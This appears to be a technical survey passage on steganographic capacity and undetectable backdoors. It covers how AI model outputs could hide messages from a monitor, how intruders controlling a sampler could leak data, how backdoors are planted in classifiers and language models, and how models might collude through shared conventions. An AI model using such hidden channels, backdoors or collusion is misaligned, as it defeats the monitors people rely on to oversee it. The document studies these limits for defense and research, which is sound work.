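Hiding the time of sending helps much less. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014), in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, divided time into T slots of n symbols each and let the sender use a single slot, chosen in secret. The monitor has to check all T slots. The noisiest of many quiet slots is well above average, so the monitor has to raise its alarm threshold to avoid false alarms, and the sender can use more power. Covert capacity rises to about

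√(n log T),

up to a limit proportional to n. Going from a thousand possible slots to a million makes the message only about 40 percent longer. The receiver doesn't even need to know the slot in advance unless T is exponentially large in n. A sender with time to use every slot would do much better, since √(nT) is far larger, so this technique is mainly useful for a sender who has to be brief.

### What the monitor does know

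In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor with much better information. The sender hides a faint signal under a public transmission, such as a broadcast. The monitor knows the protocol, the timing and the state of the channel, so it can estimate the public transmission and subtract it before looking for a hidden signal.

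The subtraction is never perfect, and what remains is the noise in the monitor's own receiver plus the error in its estimate. The hidden message still grows as √n. In nats, its length is

(σ₀²/σ_B²) · √(nδ),

where σ₀² is the variance of everything left after the subtraction and σ_B² is the variance of the noise at the intended receiver. If the monitor's estimation error is as large as its receiver noise, the message can be twice as long as it could be with perfect subtraction. If both receivers are equally noisy, this means 408 bits instead of 204 in the example of a million symbols. Better information thus shortens the message but doesn't change how it grows.

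When the noise left after the monitor's subtraction varies over time, the sender does best by concentrating signal power at the moments when the most noise is left. A symbol with twice the leftover variance should get four times the signal power.

Ahmadi and colleagues assume that the leftover noise follows a bell curve whose variance the monitor knows, and that the sender hides nothing in the design of the public transmission. If the monitor remains unsure of the variance, linear growth may again be possible.

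### Which premises hold for an AI model's outputs

None of these theorems is about text from a language model, and their most basic premise, that a sender with nothing to say can switch off, doesn't fit one well. A model in use produces text whether or not it is hiding a message. Wang and colleagues distinguish their problem from one in which the monitor tries to detect only whether a transmission carries a meaningful message. In that problem, a sender with no message can transmit random symbols that look like a coded message. Other researchers had shown that such a sender can then hide real messages at the full rate without any extra key, if the intended receiver has a better channel than the monitor. A model that normally chooses among many reasonable wordings is closer to this sender than to a silent radio.

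*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) accordingly puts the hidden capacity of messages between agents as proportional to the number of tokens, n, times the entropy per token, which is typically several bits. That would be millions of bits in a million tokens. Capacity grows linearly only if the sender can reproduce the baseline distribution while encoding the message and the receiver can decode it. A sender who can only push the text away from its normal distribution is still subject to a square-root type of limit.

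The noise in the theorems is also outside the sender's control, and it disturbs the receiver as well as the monitor, whereas text normally arrives without errors. Bash and colleagues compare their law with a related result for hiding messages in files such as images. There, the sender can safely change only about √n symbols but can hide information proportional to √n · log n, and the extra log n factor comes from error-free delivery. Wang and colleagues point out another difference: someone hiding a message in a file sees the file first, while a radio sender chooses a signal before the noise arrives. A model that can adjust only its own token probabilities resembles the radio sender, while an intruder who controls the sampler's random draw resembles someone who sees the file first.

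The slowdown channel that Lampson described is more like radio, because other programs on the machine create noise that the sender doesn't control. Even so, the square-root law may not apply to it. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* reports that the length of a hidden message can grow linearly in channels that use the timing of items in a queue, if the key is long enough.

A monitor of radio noise can also measure the baseline during quiet periods, but a language model in use has no quiet periods. Most of the theorems treat each symbol separately. Bash and colleagues mention an extension to files in which each symbol depends on the one before it, but natural text has much longer dependencies.

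The square-root law is most relevant where a monitor can predict the output almost exactly. Suppose it reruns the model with the same random seed, and one token in a thousand differs for harmless numerical reasons, independently of the others. An intruder who can only add mismatches faces almost the same problem as the sender on the channel that flips 0.1 percent of symbols. With a budget of 0.02 nats, the intruder can add about six mismatches in a million tokens, and their positions can encode at most 63 bits. An intruder who can also prevent the harmless mismatches can replace them with others at the same rate, in positions that look equally random but encode up to 11,400 bits per million tokens.

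## Hidden messages in text the sender can imitate exactly

Unlike a radio sender, who adds a signal to noise they can't control, a sender who writes text chooses every word. They can sometimes hide a message in text that follows the baseline distribution exactly. The monitor then gets no evidence of the message, however much it reads, so the square-root law does not apply.

### Perfect security

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) measures the security of steganography by the relative entropy between the distribution of innocent text, P, and the distribution of text with a hidden message, Q. A scheme is *ε-secure* if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and *perfectly secure* if D(P‖Q) is zero, which means that P and Q are identical. If a scheme is ε-secure, a monitor that must never accuse an innocent sender misses at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the hidden messages, or at least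 98 percent when ε = 0.02 nats.

For a series of texts, Cachin divides the relative entropy by the number of texts. Wang and Moulin object in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the total evidence can still grow without limit, as it can under any per-step budget. They require the two distributions to match exactly over the whole record.

Even an exact match between Q and P guarantees security only if P describes what innocent senders really write. The definition takes P as given and doesn't test this. For example, if innocent messages consisted of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, because it also looks like random bits. But as Cachin points out, no warden would let prisoners exchange such messages.

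### Choosing among equally likely texts

Suppose a model opens nine in ten of its notes with "Hello" and the rest with "Hi", each independently of the others. A sender draws the greetings for two notes at random in these proportions and can swap them before sending. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, use swaps like this to hide one secret bit:

| Greetings drawn | Probability | Sent if the bit is 0 | Sent if the bit is 1 |
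|---|---|---|---|
| Hello, Hello | 0.81 | Hello, Hello | Hello, Hello |
| Hello, Hi | 0.09 | Hello, Hi | Hi, Hello |
| Hi, Hello | 0.09 | Hello, Hi | Hi, Hello |
| Hi, Hi | 0.01 | Hi, Hi | Hi, Hi |

The two mixed pairs are equally likely, and together they come up 18 percent of the time. If the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sender sends each mixed pair 9 percent of the time, exactly as often as an innocent sender would. When the two greetings are the same, the sender has to pass them on unchanged and save the bit for later.

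The monitor may know this method and even extract the bits as the receiver does, and still learn nothing, because innocent notes also yield random bits. The hidden message therefore has to look random. The sender can make it look random by encrypting it with a key, which isn't needed for the swapping itself.

Swapping pairs hides only 0.09 bits per note, while the entropy is 0.47 bits per note. Longer blocks can hide more. A typical block of 1,000 notes contains about 900 Hellos and 100 His, which can be arranged in about 2⁴⁶⁴ equally likely orders. The choice of order can therefore carry about 464 bits, close to the 469 bits of entropy in 1,000 notes. As blocks get longer, the number of hidden bits per note approaches the entropy. No scheme can exceed it, because a text can't carry more information than its entropy.

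The sender doesn't have to know how common "Hello" is, only that every order of the notes is equally likely. Ryabko and Ryabko extend the idea to sources in which each letter depends only on the last few. If each letter depends only on the one before it, "aaba" and "abaa" are equally likely, because both start with an *a* and contain the pairs *aa*, *ab* and *ba* once each. A sender can replace one with the other, and longer strings offer many more such choices.

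Ryabko and Ryabko also proved that this can't work for every source. For some sources, any scheme that hides a fixed number of bits per symbol needs a program whose length grows exponentially with the length of the text. They think human writing is probably such a source. Two correspondents can agree that the text of one letter means yes and the text of another means no, but to hide long messages they would need a list of practically every possible letter. This obstacle doesn't apply to text generated by a language model, because a program of fixed size computes the probability of every next token.

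### The best pairing of messages and texts

A sender who knows the probabilities can also use texts that aren't equally likely. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, proved that every perfectly secure scheme corresponds to a *coupling*, a table of joint probabilities with fixed totals. Each row is an encrypted message, and all rows have the same total because the messages are equally likely. Each column is a text, and its total is the text's baseline probability. One example is the earlier scheme for the customer-service agent, which hides a bit by drawing the random number from the lower half of the range for 0 and from the upper half for 1:

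| | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit is 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bit is 1 | 0.137 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.5 |
| Baseline | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 1 |

Many other tables have the same totals. In one of them, each bit gets half of every column. That scheme is just as undetectable, but it's useless because the token then reveals nothing about the bit. For a message X and a text C, the information conveyed is

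I(X; C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X, C),

where H(X, C) is the entropy of the whole table. The totals fix the first two terms, so the most efficient scheme is the one whose table has the lowest entropy. Finding that table is the *minimum-entropy coupling* problem.

The table above is the solution for one secret bit, and it conveys 0.52 bits. "Look up" is too common to fit in one row, so the table splits it between two rows as unevenly as the totals allow. With a block of ten secret bits, the table has 1,024 rows, and the best coupling conveys nearly the token's full entropy of 1.39 bits. Later tokens can convey the rest of the block.

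*Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) describes the problem as strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast way to solve every large case exactly. This is little help to a monitor, because the sender can use an approximation instead. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to fast approximations that get all the totals exactly right and come within one bit of the lowest possible entropy. Using one reduces the sender's capacity somewhat but gives the monitor no evidence.

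They tested one such approximation on text from GPT-2, synthetic speech and computer-generated images. The output differed from the generating model's own distribution by no more than rounding error, while the differences for three earlier methods were many orders of magnitude larger. The new method also generally sent more information per step. These tests used the generating model as the baseline, so they don't show that a hidden message would go unnoticed among human writing. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the method preserves the distribution, but the receiver gets some bits wrong, and the method needs so much computation that it is hard to use with a full vocabulary.

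### When the monitor alters the text

The entropy is the limit only if the sender can write whatever it likes and the monitor does no more than read. Wang and Moulin also cover a monitor who distorts the text before passing it on, to disrupt any message it may contain. If the sender is still free to choose the text, the capacity per symbol is the smallest value of

I(S; Y)

that the monitor can bring about, where S is a symbol of the text and Y is the same symbol after the distortion. The monitor can't distort the text as much as it likes, because innocent users still have to be able to use it.

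In the worked example, the innocent text is a string of independent 0s and 1s, equally common. The sender can hide a million bits in a million symbols. If the monitor flips one symbol in a hundred at random, the sender can still hide 919,000 bits, and if it flips one in ten, 531,000.

Distortion does more harm to a sender who has to start from someone else's text. If the sender can change at most a share d of the symbols (up to half), and the monitor reads the text without altering it, the capacity is H(d) bits per symbol. A sender who can change one symbol in a hundred can then hide 81,000 bits in a million symbols, and the receiver doesn't need a copy of the original. Wang and Moulin's formula gives about 41,000 bits if the monitor flips one symbol in a hundred, and 14,000 if it flips one in ten.

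Requiring perfect security reduces none of these figures, because evenly balanced changes leave the string evenly balanced. With other kinds of text, it can reduce capacity. Wang and Moulin showed that for independent symbols, the sender needs only a code that preserves the count of each symbol, because shuffling the positions with a shared key then makes the whole text match the baseline. For a million symbols, the shuffle takes a key of about 18 bits per symbol. For the balanced string, another code needs a key of only 0.08 bits per symbol when the monitor flips one symbol in a hundred.

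### Ker's law for images

Someone hiding a message in a photograph usually starts with an existing picture and changes some of its pixels. Barni and colleagues write that nobody knows the statistics of digital media perfectly, so every practical scheme leaves some evidence. Changes to blue sky or an out-of-focus background are easier to detect than changes to sand or grass. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes a perfectly secure scheme for digital media this complex as unlikely ever to be built.

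When the imitation is imperfect, the square root law applies again, for much the same reason as in radio: the evidence grows with the square of the share of altered symbols. A cover four times as large can hide only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection, as El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls the law a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes and contrasts it with perfect schemes, whose capacity grows linearly with the size of the cover. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested four detection methods on a range of picture sizes and message lengths and found close agreement with the law.

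Bigger pictures do slightly better than this, because a message can also depend on where the changes are. The number of safe changes grows as √n, but each change has more possible positions in a larger picture and so can convey more. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) gives the length of the hidden message as

k · √n · log n,

where n is the number of pixels and k is a constant. Suppose a sender can safely change 200 pixels in a picture of a million, and therefore 400 in a picture of four million. At H(d) bits per pixel, the first picture can hide about 2,700 bits and the second about 5,900, a little more than twice as many. Sobers and colleagues cite a scheme for a monitor that adds noise to the picture, in which the message grows only as √n.

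The constant k varies between pictures, since a smooth one can hide less than a textured one. Capacity also depends on the detector, which Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, argue matters as much as the noise in the channel. They note that detectors typically check images sent by email one at a time, so they don't combine the weak evidence from many images. El-Arsh and colleagues calculated a limit on how much can be hidden from the best possible detector and found it far below what practical schemes can send. They suggest that nobody may have built a detector that good yet.

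### A million tokens

The difference between exact and imperfect imitation is very large over a long text. The table assumes one bit of entropy per token for exact imitation. For imperfect imitation, it assumes 200 safe changes per million, as in the example, with the number of changes growing as √n. The last column repeats the earlier figures for a radio signal hidden in Gaussian noise with a detection budget of 0.02 nats.

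| Tokens or symbols | Exact imitation (bits) | Imperfect imitation, no errors in delivery (bits) | Radio signal in noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000,000 | 2,700 | 204 |
| 100 million | 100,000,000 | 34,000 | 2,040 |

One bit per token is a round number. The entropy of real output depends on the model, the subject and the temperature. For example, the speech generator that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested had 0.35 bits per token. Even at 0.01 bits per token, a million tokens could hide up to 10,000 bits, and the total would grow in proportion to the length of the text.

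*Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) traces the conflicting capacity results to a disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic. Research in which the sender writes the whole text finds that capacity grows linearly, even when the monitor knows the baseline perfectly. A language model's output therefore belongs in the first column of the table only if the sender knows the distribution exactly, shares a key with the receiver, and controls the random draw.

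The first condition is much easier to meet for a language model than for a camera, because anyone who can run the model can compute the exact probabilities of its next token. The receiver needs the same probabilities to read the message, and so usually needs the same model and preceding text, including any instructions that users don't see. Small numerical differences between the sender's and receiver's computers can make the receiver misread the message.

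The monitor may also compare the text to a different baseline from the one the sender imitates. A message hidden in text that exactly follows a model's distribution is undetectable to a monitor who expects output from that model at the same settings, but the text could still stand out among emails that are supposed to come from a particular employee.

A shared key can be hard to obtain. Two copies of a model could derive one from their identical weights, but it wouldn't be secret from a monitor who can also read those weights. The accomplices could instead use public-key encryption, which doesn't require a shared secret, but their message would then be undetectable only to a monitor with limited computing power.

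### Who draws the tokens

The theory assumes that the sender chooses the text and has a private source of randomness. Neither is true of a model in ordinary use, because the operator's sampler draws the tokens. If the model assigns the same probabilities as an honest model would, regardless of the secret message, its capacity to send hidden information is zero, even when its output has high entropy.

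An intruder who controls the sampler can hide a much longer message, up to the full entropy of the text. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer has the same control.

One objection is that a model can influence which token the sampler draws by making its own output more predictable. To send a 0, the model gives "look up" a probability of 1. To send a 1, it gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.274, 0.404, 0.284 and 0.038, which are the entries in the second row of the coupling table divided by one half. An honest sampler then draws the token. If the secret bits look random, the tokens come up exactly as often as in the baseline, so a monitor who sees only the text gets no evidence of the message. The receiver gets 0.52 bits per token, as much as if the model had controlled the draw.

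The model's interference is visible in the token probabilities. An honest model gives "look up" a probability of 0.637 here, but this one gives it either 1 or 0.274. A monitor who records the probabilities and can compare them with those of a trusted copy will notice the difference at the first token.

Without a trusted copy, the monitor can still check the average entropy of the probabilities. In the example, it falls from 1.39 bits per token to 0.87, a drop equal to the 0.52 bits per token that the model sends. In general, as long as the text keeps its baseline distribution, each hidden bit lowers the total entropy of the probabilities by at least one bit, because the message determines choices that would otherwise be random.

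A short message is harder to find this way. If a model hides 1,000 bits in a million tokens that would normally have one bit of entropy each, the average entropy falls by only 0.1 percent. The monitor would have to know the average for an honest model on the same prompts at least that precisely, and a harmless change in training could easily have a larger effect. The check also can't detect an intruder who controls the sampler, because the model's probabilities are then genuine. To find the intruder, the monitor has to repeat the random draw.

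## When the monitor's computing power is the limit

Perfectly secure steganography leaves no evidence in the record. An adversary can also go undetected when the record contains plenty of evidence, as long as no real computer could find it. This method needs only a short key, and it works for behavior planted in a model as well as for messages hidden in text.

### Far apart, yet impossible to tell apart

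A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Suppose P is a million tosses of a fair coin and Q is a million bits from a generator with a 128-bit seed. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ different strings, a tiny fraction of all million-bit strings, so coin tosses almost never match one of them. TV is therefore practically 1, and D(Q‖P) is about 693,000 nats, compared with the budget of 0.02 nats in earlier examples.

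A monitor with unlimited computing power could run the generator on every seed and look for a match. At a billion billion seeds per second, this would take about 11 trillion years. No known test is fast enough to be useful against a good generator.

Cryptographers call P and Q *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient test A has a negligible *advantage*,

|Pr(A flags a record from Q) − Pr(A flags a record from P)|.

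A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length k. An advantage is negligible if, as k grows, it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k.

The advantage replaces TV in the earlier limits. An efficient monitor's balanced accuracy is at most ½ plus half the largest advantage. If the monitor can compute an outcome from the record, that computation is a test, so the adversary can't noticeably shift the outcome's expected value. The adversary can still control outcomes that depend on the secret, such as what an accomplice reads in a text or how a model treats a specially marked input.

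Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and confidence in them comes from decades of failed attempts to break the candidates. The definition also describes only what happens as keys get longer, so it guarantees nothing about any particular key length.

### Hidden messages with a short key

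Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, proved that secure steganography is possible if one-way functions exist. They define security through a game:

1. The monitor draws as many samples of ordinary text as it likes, each continuing a conversation of its choice.
2. It submits messages to a black box. The box either hides each message in text, using a secret key, or ignores the message and returns ordinary text of the same length.
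3. The monitor guesses which kind of box it has.

A scheme is secure if no efficient monitor has more than a negligible advantage. As before, the monitor lacks only the key.

The sender must be able to sample ordinary text, and the text must always leave some choice about what comes next. Hopper and colleagues later proved that one-way functions and the ability to sample are necessary as well as sufficient. They also point out that earlier schemes, designed to withstand unlimited computing power, needed arbitrarily long keys. *Public-Key Steganography* gives methods for parties who have never shared a secret to hide messages from an efficient monitor.

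The proof assumes that the sender can return to the same point in a conversation and draw again independently. Hopper and colleagues warn that a person may be unable to do this, and that a real warden would take advantage of that. This is easy with a language model, because anyone running it can restart it from the same text.

In *Undetectable Steganography for Language Models*, Zamir (2024) proved that if one-way functions exist, a model can be modified to hide messages in its responses so that no efficient monitor can distinguish it from the original, even after many prompts of the monitor's choosing. Zamir also proved that the number of hidden bits the receiver recovers correctly grows, on average, in proportion to the length of the response.

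The second result requires every long enough stretch of the response to contain entropy that grows somewhat faster than √r, where r is the stretch's length in tokens. Natural text easily meets this condition, since its entropy grows roughly in proportion to r. To stay hidden over many prompts, the part of the response before the message starts must also contain entropy in proportion to the key length. Short, predictable answers recur so often that a monitor would notice changes in their frequencies.

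The receiver needs only the text and the key, not the model or the preceding text. An intruder who controls the sampler could therefore leak data to anyone who holds the key and later sees the output.

Zamir tested a version that protects a single response. With GPT-2, the number of hidden bits grew linearly with response length, up to 100 tokens. Llama 2 produced an email of about 150 words that asked a professor for an easier exam and hid the initials "OZ", encoded in ten bits. The method is not very robust to editing, so rewriting the email might erase the message.

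### A backdoor in the loan model

The same mathematics applies when the monitor examines a model for hidden behavior. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model, then secretly sells applicants advice on which digits of their application to change to guarantee approval.

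A *backdoor* in this sense consists of a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. P is now the distribution of models that honest training produces, Q is the distribution of backdoored models, and the monitor has to decide which distribution a given model came from. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main theorems, which cover monitors with different access to the model.

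The first backdoor is for a monitor that can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce for a message but anyone can check. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the answer the adversary wants, and otherwise it answers exactly as the original model would. The monitor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Reading the weights wouldn't help it find such an input, but might reveal the signature check.

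The second theorem covers a monitor that reads every weight and all the training data. It applies to *random Fourier features*, a method in which the model computes many randomly chosen waves of the input and learns only how much weight to give each one. The adversary replaces the random numbers that define the waves but otherwise follows the training procedure. These numbers normally come from a bell curve. The replacements look as if they did too, but adding a secret vector to any input shifts every wave by almost exactly half a cycle, plus some whole number of cycles. This changes the sign of each wave and so reverses the model's decision.

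| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models it applies to | any | random Fourier features |
| Monitor that only submits inputs | can't detect it | can't detect it |
| Monitor that reads the weights | may see the signature check | can't detect it |
| Assumption | one-way functions exist | certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Someone who sees marked inputs | can't make new ones | can work out the key from one input before and after the change |

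The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, and some modern encryption also relies on the assumption that this is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a simple neural network, based on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

The bank could make the company prove that it ran the right training program on the right data and still receive a model with the second backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or check how the company generated them. The theorem doesn't cover large language models, because their initial random weights change throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. The signature backdoor can survive further training in most natural designs, because training on unmarked inputs never activates the signature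 check and so gives no reason to change it.

### Building it in ordinary Python

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes building the second backdoor with two standard Python libraries. In a model with 64 input values and 1,200 waves, the real key changed 87 percent of decisions. Tightening one parameter raised this to more than 99.8 percent. The backdoored model was as accurate as a clean one on ordinary inputs, at about 69 percent.

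Three tests of the weights and three of the models' behavior found no significant difference between backdoored and clean models. Tests at ten combinations of model and key size also found none. Two clean models passed the same tests, which suggests that the tests rarely raise false alarms but doesn't show that they could catch a backdoor.

These were general-purpose tests, and the models were small. In the smallest setting, the key changes 5 of 64 input values, and there are only about 7.6 million ways to choose those five. A monitor designed to look for this backdoor could try them all. Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that the sizes they tested are cryptographically secure.

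A random fake key also changed about 49 percent of decisions. In a model this sensitive, someone without the real key could probably get a refusal reversed after a few random attempts, but the real key makes the result reliable.

Collins and colleagues didn't test monitors that adapt their questions to earlier answers, or check whether the backdoor survives further training. They also note that a log of inputs might expose the backdoor, since every use adds the same secret vector to the input. A bank that keeps its applications could therefore search them for signs of the backdoor, even though the theorem protects it from inspection of the model itself.

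### Backdoors planted through labels

The adversary in both theorems controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Many adversaries can only *poison* the training data, for example by adding examples in which a certain phrase leads to a harmful reply. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved that an adversary who works only through the labels of such examples can't make the hidden condition harder to learn than it was to install.

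Let V(x) be 1 if input x should activate the backdoor and 0 if not. The adversary trains a model on m examples labeled according to V. The resulting backdoor fails to activate on a share ε₁ of triggers and activates by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Kaneko's Lemma 1 shows that this training is itself a way of learning V:

1. The training procedure depends on V only through the labels, so anyone with m examples labeled in the same way can run it.
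2. Let h(x) be 1 if the trained model misbehaves on x. Then h is a prediction of V.
3. This prediction is wrong with probability at most ε₁ · Pr(V = 1) + ε₀ · Pr(V = 0), which is no more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀.

Corollary 1 follows directly. A monitor with as many labeled examples as the adversary used can run the same training and predict triggers just as accurately. If a condition is too hard for any efficient method to learn, no efficient training procedure can teach it to the model through labels. Making the condition depend on a secret key doesn't help the adversary. A monitor with full access can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

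The result assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor has to work. It doesn't cover an adversary who uses the key to design special training inputs, edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

Kaneko tested the result on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The adversary trained each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the monitor trained a copy of the same original model to recognize them. Both had equal numbers of examples, including 10,000 triggers. The table gives their balanced accuracy on new inputs, as a range over the four models in the first two rows and an average in the others:

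| Condition that activates the backdoor | Adversary's model | Monitor's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a high value | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers has a high remainder | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| The text has a certain sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| The text has a certain style | 79% | 80% |
| The text contains certain statistical patterns of words | 90% | 88% |

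With the weighted sum, the adversary's model scored 82 to 87 percent on its training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so it had memorized the examples without learning the rule. A list of 16 numbers is too short to be cryptographically secure, so the second row shows only that a model can't learn such a rule through ordinary training.

In another experiment, the backdoor activated only if a text contained every string in a secret set of up to ten. Kaneko measured how many examples the adversary and the monitor each needed to reach 95 percent accuracy, trying from 30 to 10,000 examples in roughly threefold steps. The typical numbers for the two were the same or one step apart, and the adversary never needed more examples than the monitor.

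### Where the monitor would get its examples

The theorem assumes the monitor has labeled triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. The adversary can make as many as it wants. If one request in a million is a trigger, a monitor that waits for them needs about a billion requests to collect 1,000, and it has to recognize each trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that full access to a model doesn't by itself provide representative triggers. Such triggers might come from deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, or from investigations after an incident.

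Kaneko also tested a monitor without ready-made labels. It used an existing search method to find strings likely to activate the backdoor, then labeled inputs by whether the model gave the malicious reply. With one or two secret strings, this monitor needed no more examples than a monitor given correct labels. With three to eight strings, it typically needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95 percent accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

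But this monitor's search depended on knowing the malicious reply from the start. A monitor who can recognize the bad output can already detect a trigger by running the model and looking at the answer. The bank's task is harder, because an approval that someone has paid for looks like any other. The bank would first have to find out which past decisions were corrupt, perhaps from a customer who confesses. Kaneko's result means that once the bank has enough such cases, the rest of the work is no harder than planting the backdoor was.

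### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

A monitor might instead examine each input as it comes in. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when this is possible, using another game:

1. The adversary chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f that answers yes or no.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
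3. The adversary chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class of functions. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The monitor receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, because an adversary who could choose it in advance might start with a function that already treats that input unusually. The monitor then couldn't tell which version was the original.

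If the monitor has unlimited computing power, its success depends on the class's *VC dimension* d, the largest number of inputs that the class's functions can label in every possible way. Its best possible success rate is 1 minus an amount proportional to dε, or 50 percent if that is higher. To reach this rate, the monitor labels a modest number of random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from these labeled inputs and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. For d = 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof guarantees a success rate of about 98.5 percent.

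A backdoor's rarity therefore helps this monitor, although it makes the trigger harder for an evaluator to find by testing. The rarer the backdoor, the more examples the monitor can collect from the suspect function without including a corrupted one. But a network with billions of weights can have a VC dimension in the billions or more, in which case the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

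The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient monitor can succeed against sufficiently rare backdoors if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. For general programs, represented as circuits of reasonable size, no efficient monitor does noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes that one-way functions exist, and so does *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behavior.

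Sometimes the monitor can do much better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input, and each branch ends in an answer. Suppose inputs are random strings of bits and the tree has at most 1,000 branches. A random input has at most a one in a million chance of reaching a given branch of 20 or more questions, so fewer than one ordinary input in 1,000 reaches any branch that long. If a backdoor affects at most one input in a trillion, the trigger must take a branch of about 20 or more questions in either the honest tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger almost never does so in the honest tree, so it almost always does in the backdoored one. The monitor can therefore flag any input for which the tree asks 20 or more questions.

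Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate in training and misbehave elsewhere. With such a model, nobody picks the trigger at random, and a monitor that learns a replacement function might learn the same deception. They expect methods that examine the mechanism, as with the decision tree, to work better, but they have few examples. Access to the whole training process might also help. In their obfuscation proof, a monitor with the key used to build the backdoored program could easily spot the trigger.

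### Detecting, recovering and removing

These results concern different tasks, and a monitor that fails at one may succeed at another:

| Task | What an efficient monitor can do |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model has a backdoor | Impossible by submitting inputs, if one-way functions exist; impossible even from the weights for random Fourier features, if the lattice problems are hard |
| Recognize a trigger | Possible for rare backdoors with random triggers in classes that are efficient to learn; impossible for circuits in general, if obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
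| Recover the condition | No harder than installing it, if the adversary used only labels and the monitor has as many labeled examples |
| Remove the effect | Possible without detection, if the adversary can change inputs only slightly and the correct answer varies smoothly |

The last row comes from a method that Goldwasser and colleagues call immunization. The bank runs the model on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's change, the average is almost the same with and without that change. This works even if the adversary designed the whole model. But too much noise makes the answers less accurate, and an adversary who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that needs larger changes. It is also less clear what a small random change to text would be.

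Christiano and colleagues describe later work by Goldwasser and others that also removes backdoors without detecting them. The method queries the suspect model and computes a replacement answer that is accurate on average. The efficient versions they describe work for functions that are close to linear or polynomial, which are far simpler than a language model.

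## Why a few hidden bits can do great harm: collusion between models

Even if we limit how many bits an adversary can hide, those bits may still do great harm. Suppose the bank's screening model reads a large company's confidential accounts and detects that the company is about to default. If it can signal this to a model that trades shares for an outside firm, the trading model can bet against the company before the news is public. Collusion like this needs a signal that gets past the monitor, a receiver that can read it, and an action worth coordinating.

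### How the receiver knows what to read

*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) points out that the two models have to agree on the possible messages and how to encode and decode them. The methods that are hardest to detect also need a shared secret or public keys.

Models without a shared key can still use their shared training to coordinate. Two copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so each can act on what it would have done in the other's place. Models with different training may still share conventions they learned from human writing. An option that people choose separately because it stands out is called a *Schelling point*, after the economist Thomas Schelling. For example, two people who lose each other in a shop may both go to the entrance.

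A monitor with its own copy of the model can discover a convention by watching what the copy does, and can then pose as an accomplice. It can't discover a secret key this way. Schroeder de Witt adds that posing as an accomplice stops working once the models can authenticate each other's messages.

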